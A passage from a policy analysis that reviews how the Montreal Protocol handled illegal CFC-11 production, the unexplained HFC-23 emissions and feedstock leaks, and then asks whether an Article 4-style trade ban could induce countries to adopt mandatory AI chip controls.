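The treaty's accounting rules may have made it harder to bring a case against China. Destroyed chemicals do not count as production, so the CFC-11 that China seized would not necessarily have put the country over its limit of zero. But unless the CFC-11 that Minghe used came from old stock, it had been made in China or imported, and both count towards China's totals. The Zhejiang judgment could therefore have supported a complaint, but it came only in 2020, after emissions had fallen.

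### What the parties decided

The parties instead treated the emissions as a scientific and institutional problem. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, which was adopted in Quito in November 2018 and did not name China, they expressed "serious concern" about the emissions. They asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and asked every party to make sure the phase-out of CFC-11 was being enforced.

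Delegates disagreed about how far to go. According to EIA (2021), some wanted to discuss who was accountable for the illegal production and what remained unexplained about it, while others wanted to review the treaty's institutions and prevent it from happening again. CFC-11 was one of the most pressing items at the next annual meeting, in Rome, and the talks ended in the early hours of Saturday (IISD, *Summary report, 4–8 November 2019*, 2019).

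In their Rome decision, the parties mostly asked for more information. They asked TEAP to find out where the banks of CFC-11 were, what products contained the newly produced gas, and whether production of carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride could be linked to the emissions. They also reminded one another to include feedstock in their licensing systems, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. By then scientists had shown delegates preliminary measurements suggesting that emissions were already falling, which probably reduced the pressure for stronger action.

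### The fall in emissions

Many of the scientists who had discovered the rise and traced it to China published two papers in *Nature* in February 2021, one on global emissions and one on eastern China. Both showed that emissions had returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

| | 2008–12 average (Gg a year) | Period of high emissions (Gg a year) | 2019 (Gg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 (2014–18) | 52 ± 10 |
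| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–17) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019. Uncertainty about the gas's lifetime again affects the estimated change much less than the estimated totals.

The signs that had revealed the new emissions also reversed. By early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1 per cent a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres shrank from 2.9 ppt to about 2.1 ppt. At Mauna Loa in the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with other polluting gases from Asia, though those gases still rose and fell together. These changes came before the pandemic closed factories in early 2020.

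Chipperfield and colleagues attribute 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall to eastern China. No one has located the rest of the fall, or the rest of the earlier rise. If the remaining sources were in other countries, their owners stopped at about the same time without anyone publicly identifying them.

### The gas still in the foam

Ending production does not remove the CFC-11 already in new foam. The paper on global emissions estimated that undeclared production had added 90 to 725 Gg to the world's bank by the start of 2020. The range is wide because no one knows how much CFC-11 the producers made or how much escaped during manufacture. The paper on eastern China put the addition there at no more than 112 Gg.

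TEAP later estimated that undeclared production from 2007 to 2019 totalled 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes and that about 300,000 tonnes of it went into the bank. It dated the start to around 2007, much earlier than the rise in emissions:

| Period | Estimated undeclared production (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–12 | 10,000 to 40,000 |
| 2013–18 | 40,000 to 70,000 |
| 2019 | 15,000 to 40,000, possibly including recent stock |

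If this is right, the shortage of HCFC-141b explains why production grew, but not why it began.

Estimates of how fast foam releases CFC-11 range from about 1.5 to 4 per cent a year. At these rates, an extra 300,000 tonnes in foam would initially release 4,500 to 12,000 tonnes a year. The upper figure is almost as large as the increase scientists reported in 2018, and it would come from foam whose makers had stopped using CFC-11 long before.

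The damage to ozone should still be small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that every 1,000 Gg of extra emissions delays the global recovery of ozone to its 1980 level by about three years. The 120 to 440 Gg of extra CFC-11 that had escaped by 2019 would therefore delay it by

0.12 × 3 ≈ 0.4 years to 0.44 × 3 ≈ 1.3 years

They expect a delay of 0.5 to 3.1 years for the Antarctic ozone hole. By the same rule, 300 Gg in the bank would add about 0.9 years to the global delay if all of it eventually escaped. Destroying the foam properly at the end of its life could prevent part of that added delay.

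### A quick success or an unpunished violation

The fall in emissions supports a favourable view of the treaty. Scientists reported the problem in May 2018, campaigners found users in July, China sent inspectors in August, and emissions were back to normal in 2019. EIA, which had criticised China's enforcement, wrote in 2022 that its response appeared to have had an immediate effect.

A harsher view is that companies broke the treaty's central ban for at least six years, and perhaps twelve, before anyone stopped them. The treaty's own monitoring did not detect them, the parties took no action against China, and most of the producers seem to have kept their profits. Andreas Stohl, an atmospheric scientist, warned in 2019 that others would see a violation without consequences and think, "if China can do it, why not India".

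The timing only partly supports the idea that publicity ended the production. Emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, which suggests that factories in the region were making CFC-11. Those emissions fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Chipperfield and colleagues date the drop to around 2016 for CFC-12 and around 2017 for carbon tetrachloride. The paper on eastern China concluded that CFC-11 production declined during 2017 and 2018, so the decline may have begun before the discovery became public.

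A wider Chinese campaign against pollution might explain an earlier decline. The factory representative who described warnings from local officials also complained that the government was going too far in protecting the environment, which suggests that inspections were already disrupting business by mid-2018. Illegal producers seem unlikely to have reacted to NOAA scientists' discussions of the slower fall in CFC-11 at conferences in 2016, because the scientists were still asking whether the winds were responsible.

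On the other hand, companies in ten provinces still admitted using CFC-11 in the summer of 2018, and global emissions that year were as high as before. TEAP's estimates show no drop in production until 2019. Publicity and the inspections that followed probably helped end the use of CFC-11 in foam, even if some factories had already stopped making it. Production records from the illegal plants, or sales records for carbon tetrachloride, would show how much production had stopped before May 2018, but neither is public.

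Emissions have also stayed down. EIA reported that they kept falling into early 2021, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat says they later fell well below their 2008–12 level. If factories had only closed briefly during inspections, the fall would not have lasted this long.

It is unclear whether this outcome would deter another producer. Minghe earned about 1.4 million yuan from CFC-11. The court confiscated that profit and fined the company and its head a combined 750,000 yuan, so they lost about 2.15 million in all. Leaving aside the prison sentence, a company facing the same figures would expect to lose money only if its chance of getting caught were above 1.4/2.15, or 65 per cent. The risk of prison lowers the chance needed to deter a producer, perhaps by a lot, but the producers who supplied most of the CFC-11 apparently faced neither financial penalties nor prison.

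## Where measured emissions still exceed reported ones

CFC-11 emissions returned to their earlier level about a year after scientists reported the rise, but other discrepancies have lasted much longer. Since 2015, measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, have far exceeded what governments report, and in 2024 they were still about 14 times as high. Scientists have also found that factories leak much more of their ozone-depleting feedstock than the parties assumed when they exempted it, although these leaks don't break any limit on production.

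### An unwanted by-product

HFC-23 forms in plants that make HCFC-22. These plants react chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces two of the chloroform's chlorine atoms with fluorine:

CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ + 2HCl

Some of the HCFC-22 reacts again and loses its last chlorine atom, which turns it into HFC-23:

CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ + HCl

*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) puts the by-product HFC-23 at only 1 to 4 per cent of HCFC-22 output. But over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas lasts 222 years in the atmosphere, according to IISD.

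Phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant has not solved the problem, because factories now use most of it as feedstock for plastics such as Teflon. This use is exempt from the production limits and reached about 990,000 tonnes in 2024.

A plant can capture its HFC-23 and incinerate it, or use it to make other chemicals. Incineration costs money and produces nothing to sell, so for several years richer countries paid for much of it through the Clean Development Mechanism. Under this Kyoto Protocol scheme, projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions, and industrialised countries could buy the credits to meet their own targets. By 2010 these projects were destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, mostly in China.

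If the payments for destroying its waste were large enough, a plant had a reason to make more HCFC-22 just to produce more waste. In UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 facilities* (2007), a text from the UN climate talks, governments were already discussing whether new plants should get credits.

Since 2020, or since ratification if that came later, the Kigali Amendment has required each party to destroy the HFC-23 from each plant "to the extent practicable" and report what escapes. By the end of 2023, every country that reported making HCFC-22 had ratified the amendment.

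### Fourteen thousand tonnes measured, one thousand reported

The latest figures are in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which includes the scientific panel's emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| By-product that plants generated, according to governments | 23,809 |
| By-product that escaped, according to governments | 1,003 |
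| TEAP's estimate of emissions from other known industrial sources | 500 to 2,500 |
| Total emissions calculated from the atmosphere | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

Plants kept 96 per cent of their by-product out of the air if the government figures are right, but only 43 to 52 per cent if the unexplained emissions came from the same plants.

The measured total is more secure than it was for CFC-11. In 2023 the average concentration of HFC-23 was 36.8 ppt and rising by 0.97 ppt a year. One ppt of HFC-23 weighs about 12.3 Gg, so the calculation used earlier for CFC-11 gives

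12.3 × (0.97 + 36.8/222) = 14.0 Gg

Montzka and colleagues estimate that HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were 14.2 ± 0.7 Gg. The gas's lifetime has little effect on the gap between measured and reported emissions. Even if nothing in the atmosphere destroyed HFC-23, emissions would have to be about 12 Gg, more than twelve times what governments reported for that year.

Leaks from equipment containing HFC-23 could not explain the difference either. TEAP estimates that the world's fire-protection equipment holds about 1,700 tonnes of the gas, far less than one year's unexplained emissions. TEAP also considered less obvious sources, such as hydrochloric acid from HCFC-22 plants, which may carry dissolved HFC-23 to customers and release it there. At a plausible concentration, this would add only about 700 tonnes a year. Chemical reactions in the atmosphere create at most about 200 tonnes.

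TEAP was left with a difference of around 10,000 tonnes a year, equivalent to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and questioned whether governments' reports were complete. It also could not be confident that governments all calculated emissions the same way. China reported an average of 41 tonnes from each of its 23 plants and the United States 6 tonnes from each of its 10, while India reported zero. TEAP could not fully explain this variation.

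### How the gap opened

From 1995 to 2014, measured emissions differed from expected ones by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 Gg a year. Up to 2012, scientists could work out expected emissions in developing countries from the records of Clean Development Mechanism projects, which had outside verification. After that they relied on governments' reports and on estimates from HCFC-22 production.

The gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 Gg a year by 2018–19. Over roughly the same period, a few developing countries reported destroying or reusing over 15 Gg a year more HFC-23. Emissions should have fallen sharply as a result, but measured emissions rose to a record.

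The simplest explanation is that plants destroyed less than governments reported. They probably did destroy some, because the gap between measured and reported emissions from 2015 to 2019 was about 4 Gg a year smaller than the amount these countries said they had destroyed. Emissions also fell by about 16 per cent between 2019 and 2023, while reported HCFC-22 production rose by 15 per cent. The other possibility is that an unknown source happened to start emitting in about 2015. TEAP has found no sign of one, but Montzka and colleagues caution that the atmospheric data cannot show which explanation is right.

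### What the regional measurements show

The Gosan station, which helped to locate the CFC-11 emissions, also measures HFC-23. Montzka and colleagues compare its results, and those from Europe and Australia, with official figures:

| Area | Measured in 2023 (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | about 900, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | under 10 |
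| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | under 10, for all of Japan |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | about 20 (2022) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap. Its emissions fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021 but have not fallen since. Measurements from Guangzhou, in southern China, gave 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year for 2021–22, which is consistent with the results from Gosan.

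The measured regions together emitted about 6,100 tonnes in 2023, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes that no one has located. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no regional estimates after 2019, but they generated only 7 per cent of the reported by-product, or about 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, that would explain only about a fifth of the missing emissions. Most of the rest must come from parts of China or Japan that Gosan does not cover well, from plants that generate more HFC-23 than governments report, or from sources that TEAP has missed or underestimated.

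### Five decisions in five years

The parties have adopted a decision on HFC-23 at every annual meeting since 2022. They first asked TEAP how the gas forms and how much escapes, and in 2023 they asked both expert panels for updates. In 2024, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3*, they noted the gap between measured and reported emissions "with concern". The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*, adopted a year later, opened instead with appreciation for the parties' "concerted efforts". In it, the parties invited governments to examine their emissions and send more information. Only China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent further information, though 14 parties reported data on production and emissions.

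At Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged one another to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements, along with any related analysis. They also asked the scientific panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Sharing could help because Chinese stations may detect emissions that Gosan misses. But sharing is voluntary, so a government can withhold embarrassing measurements.

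EIA says the gap raises concerns about compliance, but a breach would be hard to prove. As Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* explains, much depends on the words "to the extent practicable". In projects it pays for, the Multilateral Fund interprets them as allowing emissions of up to about 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 output. By that standard, the world's plants would have been allowed to release about 1,200 tonnes in 2023. Reported emissions were below this and measured emissions were far above it, but the treaty does not set this limit. The duty also applies to each plant separately, and a regional estimate cannot show which plant failed to meet it.

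Because reporting is mandatory, a party could instead complain that another government's figures are false. It would still have to show that the unreported gas came from plants whose emissions that government had to report.

### Legal leaks from feedstock

Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) studied a different gap, emissions from feedstock, in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (*Nature Communications*, April). The parties had exempted feedstock because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that its use would decline. Instead, use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes.

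Together, these changes would increase emissions to 19 times their earlier level. If factories had used 100 tonnes in 2000 and leaked 0.5 per cent, half a tonne would have escaped. In 2024 they would have used 263 tonnes, and leakage of 3.6 per cent would have released 9.5 tonnes.

Part of the growth comes from replacing the chemicals that the treaty banned. Factories make some of the newer refrigerants from carbon tetrachloride, for example, and about 4.3 per cent of carbon tetrachloride production escapes, according to the trade article *Study Finds Leakage of CCl4 Used as HFO Feedstock Could Delay Ozone*. Luke Western, who co-wrote the study, compared this in Eos to charging an electric car with energy from fossil fuels.

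None of this breaks a production limit. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride as feedstock, and 43 tonnes escape along the way. Under the treaty,

production = 1,000 − 0 − 1,000 = 0

The answer would be the same even if the factory had leaked nothing. Susan Solomon, who also worked on the study, called feedstock chemicals "a bug in the system" in an interview with MIT.

Reimann and colleagues calculate that if leakage continues at 3.6 per cent until 2100, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later (range six to eleven) than it would at 0.5 per cent. The extra CFC-11 that had escaped by 2019 should delay global recovery by only about 0.4 to 1.3 years, so legal leaks may do several times as much damage as the illegal production. Factories could shorten the projected seven-year delay by reducing their leaks, but the parties would probably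 have to amend the treaty to make them do so.

### Why CFC-11 was easier to stop

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 | Feedstock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it clearly illegal? | Yes | No, because the duty depends on what is practicable | No, it was legal |
| Did measurements locate the source? | Much of the increase, in eastern China | About 43 per cent of emissions, mostly in eastern China | They gave a global leakage rate, not a list of leaking plants |
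| Who bears the cost of stopping? | Foam makers, who must buy a dearer chemical | Plant owners, unless someone else pays | Chemical companies |
| Did a government have reason to act? | Yes, companies had broken Chinese law | Less, since its own reports showed low emissions | Little, since no one had broken a limit |

Scientists traced much of both the CFC-11 and the HFC-23 to eastern China, so locating the source cannot explain why the outcomes differed. HFC-23 should even be easier to investigate, because China reports on 23 HFC-23 facilities and TEAP has mapped the world's HCFC-22 plants, whereas the CFC-11 producers were hiding.

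Cost probably matters more. Foam makers who gave up CFC-11 could buy a legal substitute for slightly more money. An HCFC-22 producer has to keep paying to incinerate its HFC-23 byproduct, and its customers get the same product whether or not it does. Reported and measured emissions agreed while rich countries were paying for the HFC-23 to be destroyed and outsiders were checking that it was. This suggests the payments worked, though the checks may have mattered just as much.

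The Chinese government could also treat the CFC-11 producers as criminals who had deceived it, but if it accepted the HFC-23 measurements, it would have to admit that its own reports were far too low. Other governments may be reluctant to press China on this, because measured emissions also exceed reported ones in South Korea and north-western Europe.

HFC-23 emissions from a plant in Belgium fell significantly after it was identified as a source, according to an EU submission that TEAP cites. The process shut down in 2025, when the company stopped making a wider group of fluorinated chemicals.

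Measurements can show that official figures are wrong or incomplete, but someone still has to find the plants responsible and stop them. That happened quickly with CFC-11 because production was already illegal and foam makers had an affordable alternative. With HFC-23, the parties have spent five years asking for more information, and emissions have not fallen measurably since 2022.

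## Inducing countries to adopt mandatory AI hardware controls

The Montreal Protocol required countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with substitutes that did the same jobs. A hardware mandate would require them to replace AI chips that run any program with chips that run a program only after it passes a check. Governments that expect to gain from unrestricted chips would have a reason not to join, and a trade ban modelled on the protocol's Article 4 could persuade them to do so. How well the ban would work depends largely on what the check forbids and who else can make the chips.

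### Chips that check a program first

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the strictest version, in which each AI program would have to come with a mathematical proof that it obeys agreed safety rules. Secure circuits in the chip would check the proof and block the program if the proof failed. The method relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even if it was extremely hard to find. One program that can check proofs in almost any area of mathematics is only 300 lines long. Nobody would have to trust the developer, or an AI system that had helped to write the program.

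Tegmark and Omohundro's mandate would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. Factories would not sell graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, without it. They compare this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

A country that adopted this version today would probably lose most of its AI. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy to allow easy proofs, and they expect that the approved programs would generally not be neural networks. Developers would first have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that some of the necessary components do not exist yet.

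Later proposals rely on simpler checks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest chips that enforce a ceiling on computation, or that stop working without a valid licence. Neither check requires a proof that the program is safe, so an ordinary language model could pass.

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in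 a monitored facility. A smaller group would need about two years to reach the limit. Inspectors would monitor the facilities until controls built into the chips were secure enough to take over.

Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which every new chip would need continuing approval from several governments. If a country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval and its chips would stop working. The Montreal Protocol had nothing like this, since CFC-11 could not be disabled after it was sold. But a government might hesitate to fill its data centres with chips that foreign governments can disable.

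### What exists and what Congress may require

| Control | State of development |
|---|---|
| Secure storage of secret keys on a chip | In Apple and Intel products by 2023 |
| Software that reports where a chip is | Available from Nvidia |
| On-chip monitoring that a competent state could not easily defeat | Two to five years of development still needed in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues |
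| Chips that need approval from several governments | Proposed |
| Chips that check a proof of safety | Proposed, with some components missing |

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to a hardware mandate, concerns only the location of chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitoring the inventory. A tracker can reveal that a chip has moved to China, but not what the chip is running. The bill would also order a study of further safeguards against misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, so it could lead to stronger controls later.

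The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, and the Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. As of 3 December, the three bills needed only the approval of Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, to enter the final version, according to Eastland's anonymous sources. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. By mid-November the White House had commented on the three bills but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said there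 was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

The other two bills restrict trade with China more directly. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and some other countries for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. As reported, none of the three bills would let China regain access by accepting controls on its chips, so they would work as an embargo against a rival. Article 4, by contrast, let any outsider end the ban by joining.

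### The ozone treaty as a precedent in AI governance

Researchers usually choose treaties and institutions other than the Montreal Protocol as models for international AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents including the UN's civil aviation agency, its climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and several arms control treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

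*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) invokes the Montreal Protocol to support its proposal for a single international body for the most advanced AI research and a ban on unauthorised advanced models elsewhere. It notes that every country ratified the Protocol and that the world moved from CFCs to safer HFCs. It does not mention that many users switched to something other than HFCs, or that HFCs were later limited too. It also omits that the switch was bearable mainly because a refrigerator with a new coolant still kept food cold. MAGIC would allow most current AI development to continue, but a company that wanted to build the most powerful models itself would have no substitute.

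Two other works use the Protocol for narrower purposes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines it alongside arms control treaties and the Paris climate agreement to see how a limit on AI might end. He finds that none of these agreements specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. He recommends including such conditions in an AI agreement, partly because governments may prefer one that leaves them a plausible way out. Scher and colleagues mention the Protocol as a treaty that led Congress to change American law. They cite the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, Cold War embargoes and recent American chip controls as precedents for their trade rules, but the rules closely resemble the Protocol's Article 4.

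### Rewriting Article 4 for chips

| Rule in Article 4 | Equivalent for AI chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No imports of the chemicals from non-parties | No imports of AI chips or chipmaking equipment from non-parties | Taiwan makes most of the chips and may be unable to join |
| No exports of the chemicals to non-parties | No exports of chips or equipment to non-parties | Outsiders lose access to certified chips too |
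| No imports of listed products containing the chemicals | No imports of servers containing the chips | Officials must tell certified chips from others |
| Possible limits on products made with the chemicals | Limits on models and services produced on uncertified chips | A model may show no trace of the chips |
| Discourage technology exports, and give them no new subsidies | Ban help with chip factories, including maintenance | Equipment makers lose business |
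| Exempt equipment for recycling, destruction or substitutes | Exempt equipment for inspecting chips or adding controls | Some of it may have other uses |
| Allow trade with non-parties that comply | Allow trade with outsiders that accept inspection | Someone has to decide who qualifies |
| Treat a state that rejects controls on a substance as a non-party for it | Treat a state that rejects a new chip standard as a non-party for chips under it | Standards may change often |

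Servers should be easier to handle than products containing CFCs because the list of AI products could be short from the start, while the ozone negotiators had to narrow down a very long one. Scher and colleagues think officials could recognise current AI chips by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

Trade bans would be much harder to enforce on AI models. A model is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can send abroad without going through customs. Like a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, it may show no trace of how it was made. Missing one model could matter more than missing one circuit board, however, because each board accounted for very little CFC, while a single model might be the product of a training run that the mandate forbids.

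Parties could instead restrict AI services by country, for example by banning companies from selling access to models that run in a non-party's data centres. They would not need to trace the chips, but they would also block harmless services. The restrictions would do little about models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using models released before their proposed treaty took effect.

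Outsiders can also use chips without importing them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. A fourth American bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. Scher and colleagues would let non-parties keep renting chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor those chips anyway. They mention banning rentals as an option if members need to put more pressure on outsiders.

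The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is strictest about chipmaking equipment. A member could normally buy AI chips from another member, but it could buy the equipment only if the treaty's governing council agreed unanimously. Members would normally refuse to sell either to non-parties. Their reason for treating equipment more strictly is that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could keep producing chips long after its owner had left the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, was stricter about the chemicals than about the technology.

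### An exemption for outsiders that accept inspection

A chip treaty that banned imports from non-parties would need an exemption for compliant non-parties from the first day, because Taiwan might not be able to join. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Without the exemption, Taiwan's exclusion would cut members off from their main supplier.

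Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The text of a chip treaty would also have to cover both states and customs territories to avoid the gap in the Protocol's exemption.

Who grants the exemption would matter just as much. In MIRI's draft, the governing council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. If Taiwan's exemption needed the council's approval every year, China could threaten to block the renewal. An exemption that lasted until inspectors found a violation would avoid this, but it would also remove the pressure that short expiry dates put on other outsiders to join.

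As under the ozone treaty, any country exempted from the trade ban without joining the agreement would have to refuse to trade with other non-parties. Otherwise, companies could send chips to those countries through it. American prosecutors say this already happens under export controls. In November 2025, they charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling advanced chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable.

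### Who depends on the members' chips

The best argument that a trade ban would also work for AI hardware is that very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory the chips need. CFC production was much easier to start. South Korea was quickly becoming able to supply itself with CFCs, whereas no country outside the agreement could supply itself with machines like ASML's.

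A treaty could therefore begin with a few governments and still control most of the supply. Most other countries could not build a comparable industry, so they would have to join or accept inspection to keep buying chips. Because chips age quickly, a country relying on its existing stock would fall further behind each year.

Buyers have shown how much they want these chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of them to China. Chinese companies had also begun ordering Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington had agreed to license, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Smuggling is evidence that buyers depend on the chips, but it also suggests that some chips would get past a ban.

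China is the main exception, because it has a growing chip industry that already makes some notable AI chips. It can still buy much of the equipment it needs, and the equipment maker ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, even though the United States has restricted chip sales to China for years. Some of China's progress has depended on smuggled or rented American chips, so a tighter ban might widen the gap.

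If China stayed out, it could also supply other outsiders, who would then lose less by staying out. China was similarly hard to threaten in 1990, and the ozone treaty's parties persuaded it to join by offering money. Scher and colleagues would instead make China a founding member with a veto over the council's decisions. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country. A trade ban might then work very well, but the hardest step, agreement between the two governments, would have to come first and by other means.

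### Whether chip companies would gain

CFC producers came to support a phase-out partly because they could sell the substitutes. Chip companies might gain similarly if a mandate forced customers to replace legacy chips early. The first company to meet the standard could also benefit if its rivals struggled to catch up.

So far, though, the companies have treated controls mainly as a cost. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The announcement resembles DuPont's in 1986 about CFC substitutes, except that DuPont was describing products it could sell, while Nvidia was under intense scrutiny in Congress and had its export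 business to protect.

The companies would also lose sales to countries outside the agreement. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, although it has told investors to expect no revenue from there. It has also defeated such restrictions before. In 2025, with White House support, it led a campaign that got a bill on chip exports dropped from that year's defence package.

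Equipment makers have also won concessions. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing some machines already in China, but the final version lets them do so with American permission. This change weakens the bill considerably if the machines need regular maintenance, and it suggests that members of a chip treaty would face pressure from their own companies to soften a ban.

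### What payments could cover

The Multilateral Fund paid for the extra cost of converting a factory, which an accountant could estimate. Some costs of a hardware mandate are similar. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. If certified controls added 5 per cent to the price, an invented figure, the extra cost for a data centre with 100,000 such chips would be

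100,000 × $31,250 × 0.05 ≈ $156 million

That is about two-thirds of the ozone fund's budget for its first three years, but it would be a small sum for an industry that spends $3 billion on the chips for one such centre.

The larger loss is what the owner can no longer do with the chips. A government that believes a forbidden training run would bring it great wealth or military power will want compensation for giving that up, and no committee could agree on the amount. This problem did not arise with refrigerator makers under the Montreal Protocol, because they could keep making refrigerators without CFCs.

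Members could offer access to computing instead of money. Scher and colleagues treat the right to buy and use monitored chips as a reason to join, along with security and access to AI infrastructure. The offer could appeal to a country that has no chip industry and mainly wants to use existing AI, but it would probably not be enough for one that wants to compete with the leading developers.

### The advantage of staying out

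Staying out of the ozone treaty could at best save a country some money on chemicals, but staying out of a hardware mandate might let it build AI systems that its rivals had agreed not to build. In the earlier ten-country example, a country lost 5 by leaving once everyone had joined, so leaving would be worthwhile if the advantage from unrestricted chips were worth more than 5.

Other members might then follow. Finke thinks members might have legal grounds to end the agreement if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking them, because circumstances would have fundamentally changed. He recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, since the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. A new CFC plant would have done its damage over years, so the ozone treaty's parties had more time to respond.

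Scher and colleagues add much heavier threats. Their draft requires a departing member to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. It also allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, even in countries that haven't joined. If governments believed these threats, losing trade would be a minor consideration. But a country that expected an attack might hide its data centres or protect them with its military.

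Whether countries adopt mandatory controls depends largely on what their governments believe about AI. Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled development could kill everyone, including people in the country responsible. A government that agreed would see little advantage in staying out and would mainly want assurance that others were complying, while one that thought the danger exaggerated would see the mandate as an attempt to hold it back. The ozone negotiators also faced disagreement about the science, but no country thought ozone loss would make it more powerful.

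### Refusing chips or refusing the equipment to make them

Article 4 stopped parties from selling outsiders a harmful product. A chip treaty copied from it would stop members from selling outsiders chips with safety controls, since certified chips are the only new chips members could make. Outsiders would then have a stronger reason to build their own chips, which would have no controls. Buyers might prefer those chips anyway, because a certified chip does nothing extra for its owner and its controls sometimes stop it from working.

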